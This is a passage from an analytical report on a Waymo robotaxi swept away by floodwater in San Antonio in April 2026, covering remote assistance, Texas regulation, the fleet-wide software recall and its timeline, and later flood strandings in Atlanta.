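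False alarms are another possible reason. Suppose one wet patch in 1,000 is impassable, and a detector catches 95% of those but also raises an alarm for 2% of harmless patches. In 1,000 patches, it would raise about one correct alarm and 20 false ones. Engineers testing it in ordinary rain would see almost only needless stops, and would be tempted to make it less cautious.

If one patch in 20 is untraversable during a severe storm, the same detector raises about 48 correct alarms and 19 false ones per 1,000 patches, so about 70% of its alarms are correct. The system should therefore stop much more readily when a flash flood warning is in force. A warning covered most of the service area from early afternoon on 20 April. Waymo has not said whether its cars took warnings into account in this way.

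Needless or badly placed stops cause harm. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes, worsening a traffic jam. Still, a blocked lane is much less harmful than a car in a creek, and the company could reduce the disruption by closing the street on its maps sooner.

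Other incidents cast doubt on whether the problem was confined to faster roads. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces Waymo's report on an incident in Austin, Texas, in October 2025. At 12:37 a.m., in rain, an I-Pace with no driver went straight through an intersection into standing water. The water hit its front, rear and underside and damaged it, and a tow truck took it away. The report gives the car's speed as 20 mph and marks the trip as within Waymo's scope of operation.

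The public copy does not name the street or give its speed limit. If the car had slowed to 20 mph on a faster road, the incident closely resembles the loss of the car in San Antonio six months later. If the street had a low speed limit, Waymo's description of the defect may be too narrow. The same question about road speed applies to McCullough Avenue, where high water trapped a Waymo earlier in April.

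Futurism reported that during another Austin storm, one Waymo stopped in what looked like mild conditions, while at least two others drove into a flooded stretch of road and then stopped in the water. Short videos cannot show what the sensors detected, but they suggest that Waymo's cars were both stopping unnecessarily and failing to avoid floodwater.

### Remote assistance

Waymo's cars can request help from a person. Waymo explained how this works in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the practice (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The agents who respond do not watch the cars continuously. The driving system sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. An agent then answers a question or suggests a path, and the system can accept or reject the advice. Waymo says its agents do not steer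 or drive the cars.

An answer from a remote agent takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look at the scene. Little of this comes from the connection, which has a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. While it waits, the system keeps driving and often resolves the question itself. Waymo told Markey that remote assistance is not designed to help a car avoid collisions in real time.

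If a remote answer takes five seconds, a car travels 293 feet in that time at 40 mph and 147 feet at 20 mph. Remote help is therefore of little use for a flood close ahead unless the car stops before requesting it. A car that only slows down may enter the water before a person has looked at it.

By Waymo's description, a flood that the system rated "potentially untraversable" was a suitable reason for the car to ask for advice. Waymo has not disclosed whether the car sent a request on 20 April, whether anyone answered, or what the answer was. The car may also have received bad advice. Every company that answered Senator Markey claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office (2026) wrote that a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation of another Waymo incident "casts doubt on this claim".

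Staffing could also be a problem in a storm. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on a normal day, when most cars need no help, but heavy rain can cause many cars in one city to request help at once. Waymo has not published response times for such conditions.

The letter also describes the tool for high-speed roads, with which a specially trained agent can prompt a car stopped in the lane next to the shoulder to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It could move a stopped car out of traffic if the shoulder was not also flooded.

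Before the flood, Phil Koopman, an independent specialist in automated-vehicle safety, argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together, however they divide the work. By that standard, it matters little whether the car failed to request help or an agent failed to give it, because the two together let an empty car enter a flood that its own system had flagged.

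### The comparison with human drivers

People also drove into floodwater in San Antonio that night, and most of the fire department's roughly two dozen high-water calls involved stalled cars. Many of those drivers had probably received the same warnings on their phones. Chou pointed out that the depth of dark water is hard for anyone to judge. A driver who is late or nearly home may also take a chance. It would be unfair to expect the robotaxi never to meet a flood or misjudge one.

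The car's system had already flagged the danger. Some human drivers also notice the water, slow down and carry on, and safety campaigns exist to discourage this. Waymo's case for replacing human drivers rests on removing human errors, so the fact that people make the same mistake is a poor defence. Waymo (2019) itself took a stricter view, writing that there are conditions "that no driver, human or technology, should drive in".

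A comparison of rates would be more useful, but the figures for one do not exist. Waymo had launched in the city with dozens of cars and lost one, while residents own hundreds of thousands of cars and made about two dozen emergency calls. The robotaxis did worse per vehicle on those numbers, but one loss is too few to support a reliable rate, many residents' cars were parked at home, and some stranded drivers never called for help. It would help to know how many miles Waymo's cars drove in the storm and how many floods they correctly stopped at.

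One person's decision to drive through a flood affects one car and whoever is in it, but Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled systems had the defect. Any of its driverless cars might therefore have driven into floodwater on a similar road, with or without a passenger.

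## Waymo's pause, the recovery and the local authorities, 20 April to mid-May 2026

Waymo suspended rides throughout San Antonio on Monday 20 April, the day floodwater swept the car away. It resumed them in September, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo itself decided when to stop, because Texas bars cities from regulating driverless cars and the state's permit system had not yet started.

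### The pause during Fiesta

Waymo spokesman Chris Bonelli confirmed the pause in a statement that local outlets carried on Tuesday. He attributed the pause to "the flooding in San Antonio" and said the company was still monitoring road conditions. WMMO wrote that Waymo paused on Monday after the water had swept the car away, but WMMO was summarising another outlet's story, and Waymo has not said what time the pause began.

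Koithan said the cars were coming off the streets during Fiesta. The pause also ended the new rides to the airport. It probably had little effect on the city's transport because the service was still small.

Bonelli told the San Antonio Express-News that service would return "when it's safe to do so". FOX 4 reported that, as of Tuesday evening, Waymo had given no date and was still trying to recover the car.

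### The recovery near Pletz Park

Waymo has not said whether it knew where the car was during those first days. A robotaxi normally reports its position to its operator, but flooding can cut its power or data connection. On Tuesday the company told KSAT only that it was coordinating with authorities. The creek had dropped below flood stage downstream that morning, so high water alone probably does not explain why the recovery took until Friday. Waymo may have needed the time to find the car or to get heavy equipment to it over muddy ground.

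Waymo retrieved the car from Salado Creek near Pletz Park on Friday 24 April, the day it decided on the recall. The work took most of the day. The Express-News published details the following Tuesday in a story that Government Technology reprinted with statements from Waymo, the Fire Department and the city.

Waymo said it had recovered the car safely "in coordination with local emergency teams" and thanked the city's first responders. The Fire Department said it had taken no part in the recovery. A city spokesman said San Antonio Park Police had given Waymo access to the Greenway Trail system, a network of paths along the city's creeks.

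All three statements can be true. Park Police are police officers, and opening a trail to a recovery crew is a form of coordination. Waymo may also have been thanking first responders for their work throughout the storm. But anyone who read only Waymo's statement would probably think rescuers helped pull the car out, when the only help the city confirmed was access to the trail.

Neither Waymo nor the city described the car's condition or named the people who lifted it out. Texas law requires every automated vehicle to carry a recording device, so the car should have carried a record of its last drive. At least some data survived, because Waymo later told its federal regulator that the car had detected the water and slowed down. Waymo could have received that data by radio before the car lost its connection, or read it from the hardware after Friday.

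No later report shows that the San Antonio Police Department released the records the Express-News had requested. The records may not contain much, because if nobody called the police to the road on Monday night, the department's only first-hand record could be of the recovery.

### The return that Waymo put off

By 28 April the service had been closed for more than a week, and the Express-News called this Waymo's longest known stoppage anywhere. Earlier pauses, for floods in Phoenix, protests in Los Angeles and a power failure in San Francisco, had lasted a few days at most. Texas Public Radio later called it only the company's longest pause in San Antonio.

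Waymo's cars were already back on the road, though the public could not book them. The company told the Express-News that it was doing "validation testing with trained specialists in the car". It said it was reviewing its San Antonio operations "to refine our flood monitoring mitigations" and would resume service soon. It did not say what the specialists were testing or what results it would require before carrying riders again.

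On Sunday 10 May, *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) reported that riders could expect the service back that week, but gave no source for this. It also mentioned Waymo's earlier commitment to re-evaluate, before restarting, how its cars respond to flood-prone areas and severe weather alerts.

Waymo did not resume passenger service that week. On Wednesday 13 May, Navarro and Clayton reported that Waymo was operating in the city without serving riders. In *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles after car drives into*, Pope and Salazar (2026) wrote that the cars had resumed autonomous driving but would carry no passengers "until further notice". Bonelli told Sundeen that Waymo would notify customers when the service resumed. None of these reports makes clear whether the cars still had specialists on board to supervise the autonomous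 driving.

The recall alone does not explain why Waymo's return to San Antonio was delayed. News of it came out between the two sets of reports, when Waymo was still developing a lasting remedy and may have been reluctant to invite riders back in the city where it had lost a car. But the recall covered its whole driverless fleet, and Navarro and Clayton noted that the company was operating in 11 other cities. Waymo has not given a reason for the delay. It may have judged San Antonio's flood risk to be higher, or its testing there may have gone badly.

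### What San Antonio could do

In 2017, Texas passed Senate Bill 2205, which set uniform statewide rules for driverless cars and overrode local authority over them, as the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that policymakers and transport experts said the industry needed this to grow. Kelly Hancock, the state senator who sponsored the bill, told the Tribune in an earlier article that it was meant to "keep government from getting in the way of transportation innovation" while still protecting the public.

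The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) revised the law but kept its ban on local rules, so a city, county or other local body "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. A franchise is a city's permission for a company to run a service on its streets, often with conditions attached. San Antonio therefore could not have made Waymo stop during flash flood warnings, keep its cars off roads beside creeks, or share the results of its review before riders returned.

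The city kept its ordinary powers over traffic. It could close a flooded road to everyone, and city police could ticket Waymo if one of its cars broke a traffic law. There is no report of a ticket for the events of 20 April.

A dispute in Austin shows that tickets may achieve little. Between August 2025 and early March 2026, the Austin school district's police issued Waymo 25 tickets for illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo paid them on time. In November the district asked the company to pause service while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. It updated its software that month and issued a recall in December after similar violations in Atlanta. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

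### The state's new authorisation

The 2025 law also created a state permit for companies that carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 90 days after the final rules came into force. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* gives 27 February 2026 as the date the rules came into force and 28 May as the start of enforcement, 38 days after Waymo lost its car.

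The legislature had told the agencies to adopt their rules by 1 December 2025. If the rules had also taken effect by then, companies would have needed a permit from about 1 March, seven weeks before the flood. Instead, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) came out on 21 April, while Waymo's car was still in the creek, and told companies that they could now apply.

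| | On 20 April 2026 | From 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules for automated vehicles | Banned | Banned |
| State permit for commercial driverless service | Not needed | Needed |
| Recording device in the car | Required | Required |
| Ability to stop safely if the driving system fails | Not specified | Required |
| Plan for emergency services | Not required | Required |
| State power to suspend a company's permit | None | Yes, mainly where serious injury is likely |

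The permit is free and does not expire. The applicant states in writing that its cars are registered and insured, meet federal standards, carry a recording device, and can obey traffic law and reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip should not continue. The department must approve any complete application. The law does not provide for a driving test or require the company to explain how its cars handle floods.

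Even the requirement for a safe stop might not have covered the San Antonio incident. The law's wording is aimed at failures that leave the driving system unable to do its job, rather than at bad decisions by a working system. By Waymo's account, the system was still working on 20 April, since it detected the water.

### What the law requires for emergencies

The older rules contained very little about emergencies. After a collision, a company had the same duties as any other driver, such as reporting the crash. Those duties probably did not apply to an empty car that floated away without hitting anyone or anything.

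The 2025 law also requires the company to file a plan with the Texas Department of Public Safety telling police, firefighters and ambulance crews how to deal with its cars. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, and how to remove it from the road and tow it. It must also include any other information about hazardous conditions that the company or the manufacturer considers necessary, so they decide whether to mention floods.

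Such a contact would be useful in a flood. A crew that sees a car in a creek at night has to assume someone may be inside, and could send rescuers into dangerous water to search an empty vehicle. The crew could call the company to find out whether anyone is in the car. But the plan covers only what emergency workers do once they encounter a car. The law does not require a company to stop its service when the National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning.

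San Antonio already had an informal version of such a plan. City spokesman Brian Chasnoff told The Texas Tribune in March that Waymo had met the police and fire departments late in 2025 to familiarise them with its vehicles. He said both had received training and quick-reference guidance on dealing with unresponsive cars, contacting the company and redirecting cars away from an incident, but he did not mention flooding.

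### When the state can step in

Since 28 May the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles has been able to suspend, revoke or restrict a permit if a car is unsafe and endangers the public. The law allows this only if the car's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to cause it. The department's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), an information sheet for police dated 11 May, uses looser wording and invites officers to report driving that "could result in" such an injury.

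The process is also slow. The department must first send the company a notice with its evidence and give it a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the company does not certify that it has done so, the department issues a decision. The company then has 10 days to request a review, which can take another 10, and the suspension starts only when the review ends. After that the company can ask for a hearing, and if the hearing is not held within 60 days of the department's final determination, the company automatically gets its permit back. The department can, however, suspend a permit immediately when a company fails to keep its documents up to date.

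If these powers had been in force in April, the department would have had a reasonable case for using them. The car was empty, but a similar incident could have killed a passenger. A suspension would have changed little at first, since Waymo had already stopped its service. The power to require a written explanation would have been more useful. A company that certifies that it has corrected a problem must explain how, for example by listing changes to its driving system or operations. In April and May, Waymo did not have to give Texas such an explanation before deciding when to bring riders back.

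### What officials asked for

No San Antonio council member is on record commenting on the lost car or asking Waymo for changes. The Fire Department's only known comment on the recovery is that it was not there, and the police made no public statement about it. Clayton wrote that Waymo's arrival had raised questions about how driverless cars interact with emergency responders in severe weather, but did not attribute them to any official.

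The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles is not known to have commented on the incident either. On 2 June, six weeks after the flood, its *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced that the public could now submit complaints about serious safety concerns.

In *Waymo pauses San Antonio service after a car is swept away*, the San Antonio Current asked whether Texas needed more regulation, with at least six other driverless-car companies expanding into the state. It also noted that, days before the flood, television stations had shown a Waymo going the wrong way through the pickup lane of an elementary school in Alamo Heights.

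Officials in Austin were more outspoken, though about a different emergency. On 1 March a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting at a bar, until a police officer drove the car into a nearby garage. Local emergency officials said the delay had not significantly hindered the response. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) covered a council committee meeting on 29 April, where council member Zo Qadri showed a bystander's video of a Waymo. The committee had invited Waymo to explain how its cars handle emergencies, but the company did not attend. State law prevented the council from imposing rules on Waymo.

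## The recall, 24 April to 12 May 2026

Neither San Antonio nor Texas could make Waymo explain how it lost the car, but federal law required the company to report any safety defect it found. On Friday 24 April, the day its crew retrieved the car from Salado Creek, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the driving system on every car that could run without a driver. The company had already restricted where and when those cars could drive, and the recall took none of them off the road.

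### What a recall means when the maker owns the cars

In a recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the government and remedies it. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety "shall notify" the government, owners, purchasers and dealers. The Secretary of Transportation, whose powers NHTSA exercises, can also decide that a defect exists and order a recall after hearing the manufacturer's arguments. In both cases, the Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* requires the manufacturer to remedy the defect free of charge but lets it choose how.

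Waymo called this a "voluntary software recall" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). It was voluntary in that the government did not order it. But once the Safety Board had decided that the defect affected safety, Waymo had to report and remedy it, and could have faced civil penalties for failing to report it.

The word "voluntary" is also weak evidence about outside pressure. Waymo used it for its school-bus recall in December 2025, when NHTSA was already investigating how the cars behaved around school buses, as The Washington Times reported. In its account of the flood recall, Waymo mentions no federal investigation, and the Board made its decision only four days after the car was swept away.

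The recall covered software. NHTSA (2016) wrote in a guidance bulletin that it treats software as vehicle equipment and that its powers over defects extend to fully self-driving cars. The bulletin is not binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law. Waymo accordingly reported a defect in its driving system, not in the cars, which other companies build.

Much of recall law deals with cars the manufacturer has sold. It provides for letters to owners, notices to dealers and refunds for people who have already paid for a repair. Waymo owns every affected car, so it told NHTSA that it had no one to notify. Ownership also makes a recall more complete, because no repair depends on an owner responding to a letter.

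NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) limits the reporting rule to vehicles and equipment that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". Waymo's cars arguably never have, so the rule may not fully apply to them. Waymo did not raise this point in its flood report, and it has filed reports on several other defects in the same fleet.

### How the dates fit together

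A manufacturer has five working days to report a defect after deciding that it affects safety. The Safety Board made that decision on Friday, 24 April, so the deadline was Friday, 1 May.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 20 April | Floodwater sweeps the car away; Waymo restricts its fleet's operations |
| Friday 24 April | Safety Board decides on a recall |
| Thursday 30 April | Waymo files its report, according to Waymo |
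| Friday 1 May | Waymo's report date, according to NHTSA; last day for filing |
| Wednesday 6 May | Date on the published Part 573 report |
| Monday 11 May | NHTSA acknowledges the recall |
| Tuesday 12 May | The recall becomes public |

NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives the report date as 1 May. Several news outlets gave 30 April, including the Miami Herald in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) attributes that date to Waymo. Waymo may have sent the report from California late on Thursday, 30 April, and NHTSA's system in Washington may have recorded it on Friday, 1 May. Waymo met the deadline on either date.

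The "submission date" on these forms, here 6 May, is the date of that version of the report, not of the original filing. Anyone who took it for the filing date, as Sundeen did, could conclude that Waymo had reported late, because 6 May is eight working days after the Board's decision. A later recall over freeway construction zones shows that the two dates can differ. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) gives Waymo's report date as 12 June, while one published version of the report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), has a submission date of 17 June. NHTSA then published another version, dated 2 July.

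The flood report of 6 May is therefore probably an expanded or corrected version of the one Waymo filed by 1 May. The rule lets a manufacturer first report its name, the equipment affected and a description of the defect, then add the other details once it has confirmed them.

FOX Weather dated the agency's acknowledgement to 1 May, probably because it mistook the date of Waymo's report for the date of the letter. On 12 May, Claims Journal (2026) and other outlets reported the recall, based on documents on the agency's website.

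The public learned of the defect 22 days after the robotaxi was swept away and 18 days after the Board's decision. Waymo had already decided on the recall when, on 28 April, the Express-News published the company's comments about refining its flood monitoring. Waymo carried passengers in other cities throughout this period. The notification law covers owners, purchasers and dealers, so it did not require Waymo to tell its riders.

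### Why one lost car led to a recall of the whole driverless fleet

The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems produced from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026. Waymo included the system on every car capable of driverless operation and excluded the rest. It did not explain the exclusion, but a person behind the wheel can brake if the system fails to.

Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,791 recalled systems had the defect. Copies of the same software have the same flaws, whereas a recall for bad welds might have a much lower figure because only some of the welds would be bad. The figure does not mean that every car had driven into a flood, or would do so whenever it met one. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* credited the estimate to regulators, but it was Waymo's own.

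The loss of the car on 20 April prompted the recall. Waymo then reviewed scenarios involving flooded roads and found room for improvement, according to KTRK, which cited ABC News. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) therefore wrongly credited federal regulators with identifying the flaw. Waymo has not published the review, so it is unclear how many scenarios it examined or how often the cars failed to stop.

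Under NHTSA's guidance, one loss with no injuries can be enough to require a recall. The agency normally looks for a "significant number of failures", but it needs none if the engineering cause is known. It also treats some defects, including those that cause loss of vehicle control, as safety-related however few injuries they are likely to cause. Waymo wrote in its report that entering such a flood "can result in loss of vehicle control", so it would have been hard to argue that the defect did not require a recall.

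The long range of production dates suggests that the problem was old. In the school-bus recall, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. It recalled only the software from that release until the fix in November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). For floods, Waymo named no faulty release and went back to 17 March 2022. The construction-zone recall starts on the same date, so that is probably when Waymo built the oldest system still in the driverless fleet.

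This suggests that the weakness in the cars' response to floods had existed for years and did not come from a recent update. If so, Waymo's cars already had it when floodwater caught them in Phoenix in September 2025.

The reporting rule requires "all principal events that were the basis" for the decision, including field reports, yet Waymo left the earlier strandings out of its chronology. It could argue that they played no part in the decision, perhaps because they happened on slower roads. Waymo disclosed more in the construction-zone recall, listing 13 cars that entered closed lanes on three dates. The Miami Herald wrote that the defect caused "some vehicles" to drive into floods. That may well be true given the earlier strandings, but Waymo's report describes only one such case. The 40 mph in its account of that event is the road's speed limit, not the car's speed.

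The recall also provided a rare count of Waymo's driverless cars. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix* (2026) compared the 3,791 recalled cars with the 2,000 that Waymo had acknowledged in September 2025, and concluded that the fleet had nearly doubled in about eight months. The school-bus recall, which covered 3,067 systems as of November 2025, is a better baseline and puts the growth by April at about 24%. The fleet kept growing, and two further recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

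### What the interim remedy changed

The weather controls and map changes that Waymo introduced on 20 April were meant to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood. Waymo did not publish the rainfall or warning level that triggers the controls, or which roads it closed to its cars.

These measures can work well, and a company can apply them quickly, without writing and testing new driving software. Waymo told NHTSA that it applied them to all affected cars on the day of the loss. If the car was swept away late that evening, as seems likely, Waymo had only a few hours to do this, so the first version was probably simple. Waymo also wrote that it modified the scope "beginning on" 20 April, so it may have made further adjustments later.

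But the restrictions do not change what a car does when it reaches a flood. The number of floods that the fleet drives into depends on two things:

floods entered = floods met × chance of driving into each one

The restrictions in the interim remedy reduce how many flooded roads the cars meet, but not the chance that a car drives into one it meets. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet would meet 100 flooded fast roads in a year and drive into 20 of them. If the restrictions keep the cars away from 90, the fleet meets 10 and drives into two. Better driving software that cut the chance from 20% to 2% would also reduce the number to two, without any restrictions. With both measures, the expected number falls to 0.2 a year, or an average of one every five years.

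The example probably makes the restrictions look more effective than they are. They work best for predictable floods, on roads that have flooded before or during forecast storms. In an unexpected flood, the car has only its own detection and braking to rely on. The restrictions also target higher-speed roads, so they may do little for a car on a slow street.

Several outlets described the interim remedy as new software. Fox Business and the Miami Herald called it a software update, and Electrek reported that Waymo was sending a software fix to the whole fleet over the air. Waymo's phrase "voluntary software recall" may have led to this description, but the company said only that it was "working to implement additional software safeguards". Waymo left the type of remedy blank in its flood report, though it entered "Software" in its reports on school buses and construction zones.

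Electrek also argued that this kind of recall is equivalent to a bug fix and that Waymo's handling of it was a model for the industry. Waymo deserves some of that praise for its speed. The Safety Board took four days to decide on the flood recall, compared with 71 days from the first known event in the school-bus case and 58 in the construction-zone case. But Waymo had already corrected the software on every affected car by the time of the school-bus decision. In April 2026 it had no correction for floods, so the flood recall was not equivalent to a bug fix in the way that matters most to a passenger.

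The recalled cars stayed in service in other cities while Waymo worked on a remedy. Waymo had separately stopped carrying passengers in San Antonio on 20 April. It reported no withdrawal of vehicles in its filing. Sundeen wrote that the company "started pulling vehicles off the road on April 24", but that was the date of the Board's decision.

Readers may misunderstand the form on this point, because "Do Not Drive" and "Park Outside" appear beside the heading "Consumer Advisories". These words are part of the form's standard wording and were not advice to park the fleet. They also appear in the same place on Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone reports.

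Federal law did not require Waymo to take its fleet off the road. In a letter about an earlier Waymo recall, NHTSA explained that a manufacturer that has reported a safety defect may not sell, import or introduce into commerce any vehicle or equipment that still has it. That rule does not by itself stop a company from driving the cars it already has in service. Waymo wrote in the flood report that newly built cars "operate using the latest scope of operation".

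### The missing final remedy

In its letter of 11 May, NHTSA recorded that the remedy was "currently under development" and told Waymo to describe it in an amended Part 573 report.

The agency was demanding missing information. It did not reject the interim restrictions, accuse Waymo of breaking the law or propose a penalty. A manufacturer may report a defect before it has a remedy. The five-day deadline would make little sense otherwise, since engineers can rarely design and test a remedy in a week.

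However, Waymo had told the agency only that it was "developing the final remedy" for floods. It did not say whether the cars would stop sooner, estimate depth more accurately or turn around. The remedy in the construction-zone recall that June was also unfinished, but Waymo said the new software would keep cars out of construction zones and detect when they were inside one. In its letter on that recall, NHTSA did not demand an amended report.

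Much of the rest of the letter is standard text that fits Waymo poorly. For example, NHTSA reminds the company to submit a draft of its letter to owners, although Waymo is the only owner. The request for an amended report was the part that mattered in practice, because the answer would show whether the cars themselves had changed. NHTSA set no deadline for the amended report.

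## Later floods and the return to San Antonio, May to November 2026

The interim remedy had its first known test in Atlanta on 20 May, eight days after the recall became public. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded street during a storm and got stuck, and a passenger in another Waymo said her car also drove into water. Waymo closed its Atlanta service for about a week. Its San Antonio service stayed closed to riders until September.

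### Atlanta, 20 May

More than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026). Debris had clogged the storm drains, and the water completely covered several ordinary cars. Authorities closed all northbound lanes of the Downtown Connector, the highway through the city centre, at one overpass until crews could clear the drains, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

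The empty Waymo was stuck for about an hour, according to local reports cited in TechCrunch's *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods* (2026). Waymo then recovered it. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo, probably the same car, stopped in water almost up to its headlights. US rules require headlights to be at least 22 inches above the road, so the water may have been close to the roughly 18 inches at which an I-Pace would start to float. The car stayed on the street, presumably because the water had little current, but it could have drifted away in a current like the one in San Antonio.

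Waymo told AJC that only this car needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". That could include cars that correctly stopped short of the water as well as cars that got stuck in it, so it does not show how many made the mistake the recall was about.

At least one of the cars in trouble had a passenger. Rachel Knudsen told the television station WSB-TV that her Waymo got past one pool of water but, at a second, "didn't appear to be slowing down as much as I would have expected" (The Washington Times, 2026). The car then hit the water, which she said was not especially deep. Her account closely resembles the defect Waymo described in its recall report, which was that its cars may slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

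Knudsen also told AJC (2026) that her car got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park, and that a customer service agent had to step in manually. Waymo had told Senator Markey in February that its remote agents suggest paths but do not drive the cars, so the agent may only have suggested a path. Her account also shows that telling cars to pull over in a storm can be risky, because the place they choose may be flooded too.

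### Why the interim remedy did not prevent it

Waymo blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature of this storm" and told AJC that streets had flooded before any flash flood advisory went out. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* also reports that the car reached the water before any National Weather Service alert. The Weather Service did issue a flash flood warning during the storm, and it records the issue time of every warning to the minute, so anyone could check Waymo's claim if the company published the time the car entered the water.

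If the claim is true, the stranding exposed the main weakness of the interim remedy, which did not change what a car does when it reaches a flood. In Atlanta, unlike in San Antonio, there was apparently no warning, so avoiding the water depended on the car's own software, and the car drove in. TechCrunch concluded that Waymo's new precautions had not been enough.

Waymo also told AJC that Weather Service alerts are "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring. It did not answer AJC's question about how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. No weather alert would precede such a flood, but a car that reliably stops for deep water would be safe whatever the cause.

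Waymo had said the defect was limited to higher-speed roads, and it is unclear whether the Atlanta street was one of them. If it was, the known fault recurred on a road that the restrictions had not closed in time. If it was a slow street, the restrictions may never have applied to it, and Waymo had described the problem too narrowly. The flooded church car park is harder to reconcile with Waymo's description, because cars drive through car parks at well below 40 mph.

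It is also unclear whether NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Atlanta flood, and the agency is not known to have announced any finding about it. NHTSA had less need than usual to open a new investigation because the flood recall was still open.

### The May pauses

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service, which it runs with Uber, on Thursday 21 May. By Friday it had also stopped carrying riders in Austin, Dallas and Houston. News outlets generally counted five closed cities, including San Antonio, which had been closed since April. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) described the San Antonio closure as continuous, although CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in San Antonio amid weather concerns* could suggest that service there had resumed and stopped again. Semafor counted six closed cities three days later and may have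 included one that closed over the weekend.

Unlike the closure in Atlanta, Waymo's closures in three large Texas cities were based on a forecast. Waymo said it had acted "out of an abundance of caution for the forecasted severe weather". The Weather Service expected severe thunderstorms in the region on Friday and possible flash floods along the Gulf Coast on Saturday, at the start of a holiday weekend. A month earlier, Waymo's cars had still been driving in San Antonio on a day when forecasters put most of the service area under a flash flood warning.

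In the same week, Waymo paused all freeway driving, mainly because of how its cars behaved in construction zones. Quartz (2026) reported that service on ordinary streets continued in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The pause probably also reduced the flood risk, because the cars drive fastest on freeways and need the most distance to stop there.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta in the last week of May, after a closure of about a week. That was probably long enough to revise its weather rules or wait for drier days, but hardly long enough to write and test new driving software. Riders in San Antonio waited five months, even though Waymo used the same recalled driving system in both cities and the Atlanta storm had put a passenger at risk. Waymo has not explained the difference.

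### The summer and the missing flood remedy

It is unclear exactly when Waymo reopened in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The fullest published account of the summer, by CultureMap San Antonio (2026), is unreliable on this point. According to that account, Waymo pulled all 3,791 of its vehicles after the Atlanta flood, audited potential flood zones and then gradually returned to less flood-prone cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles.

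That sequence conflicts with the other evidence. Waymo decided on the recall almost four weeks before the Atlanta flood, and the recall took no cars off the road. Street service in Phoenix and Los Angeles continued in May, according to Quartz, and Atlanta reopened before the summer began. Floodwater had also trapped several Waymos in Phoenix the previous September, which makes it an odd example of a city with little flood risk. The account may have confused the return of freeway rides in Phoenix and Los Angeles with the return of the whole service. The audit of flood zones is more plausible, because Waymo would have needed something like it to decide which roads to close on its maps, but no results have become public.

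On 11 May, NHTSA asked Waymo for an amended recall report describing the final remedy. By late November, no such report was known to have been published. Waymo may have sent NHTSA something that the agency had not yet released, though the agency published the original flood report within days of its date.

The construction-zone recall moved much faster. Waymo reported that defect on 12 June and described a software remedy in an amended report dated 2 July, 20 days later. The company could evidently prepare such a document quickly once it had a remedy to describe.

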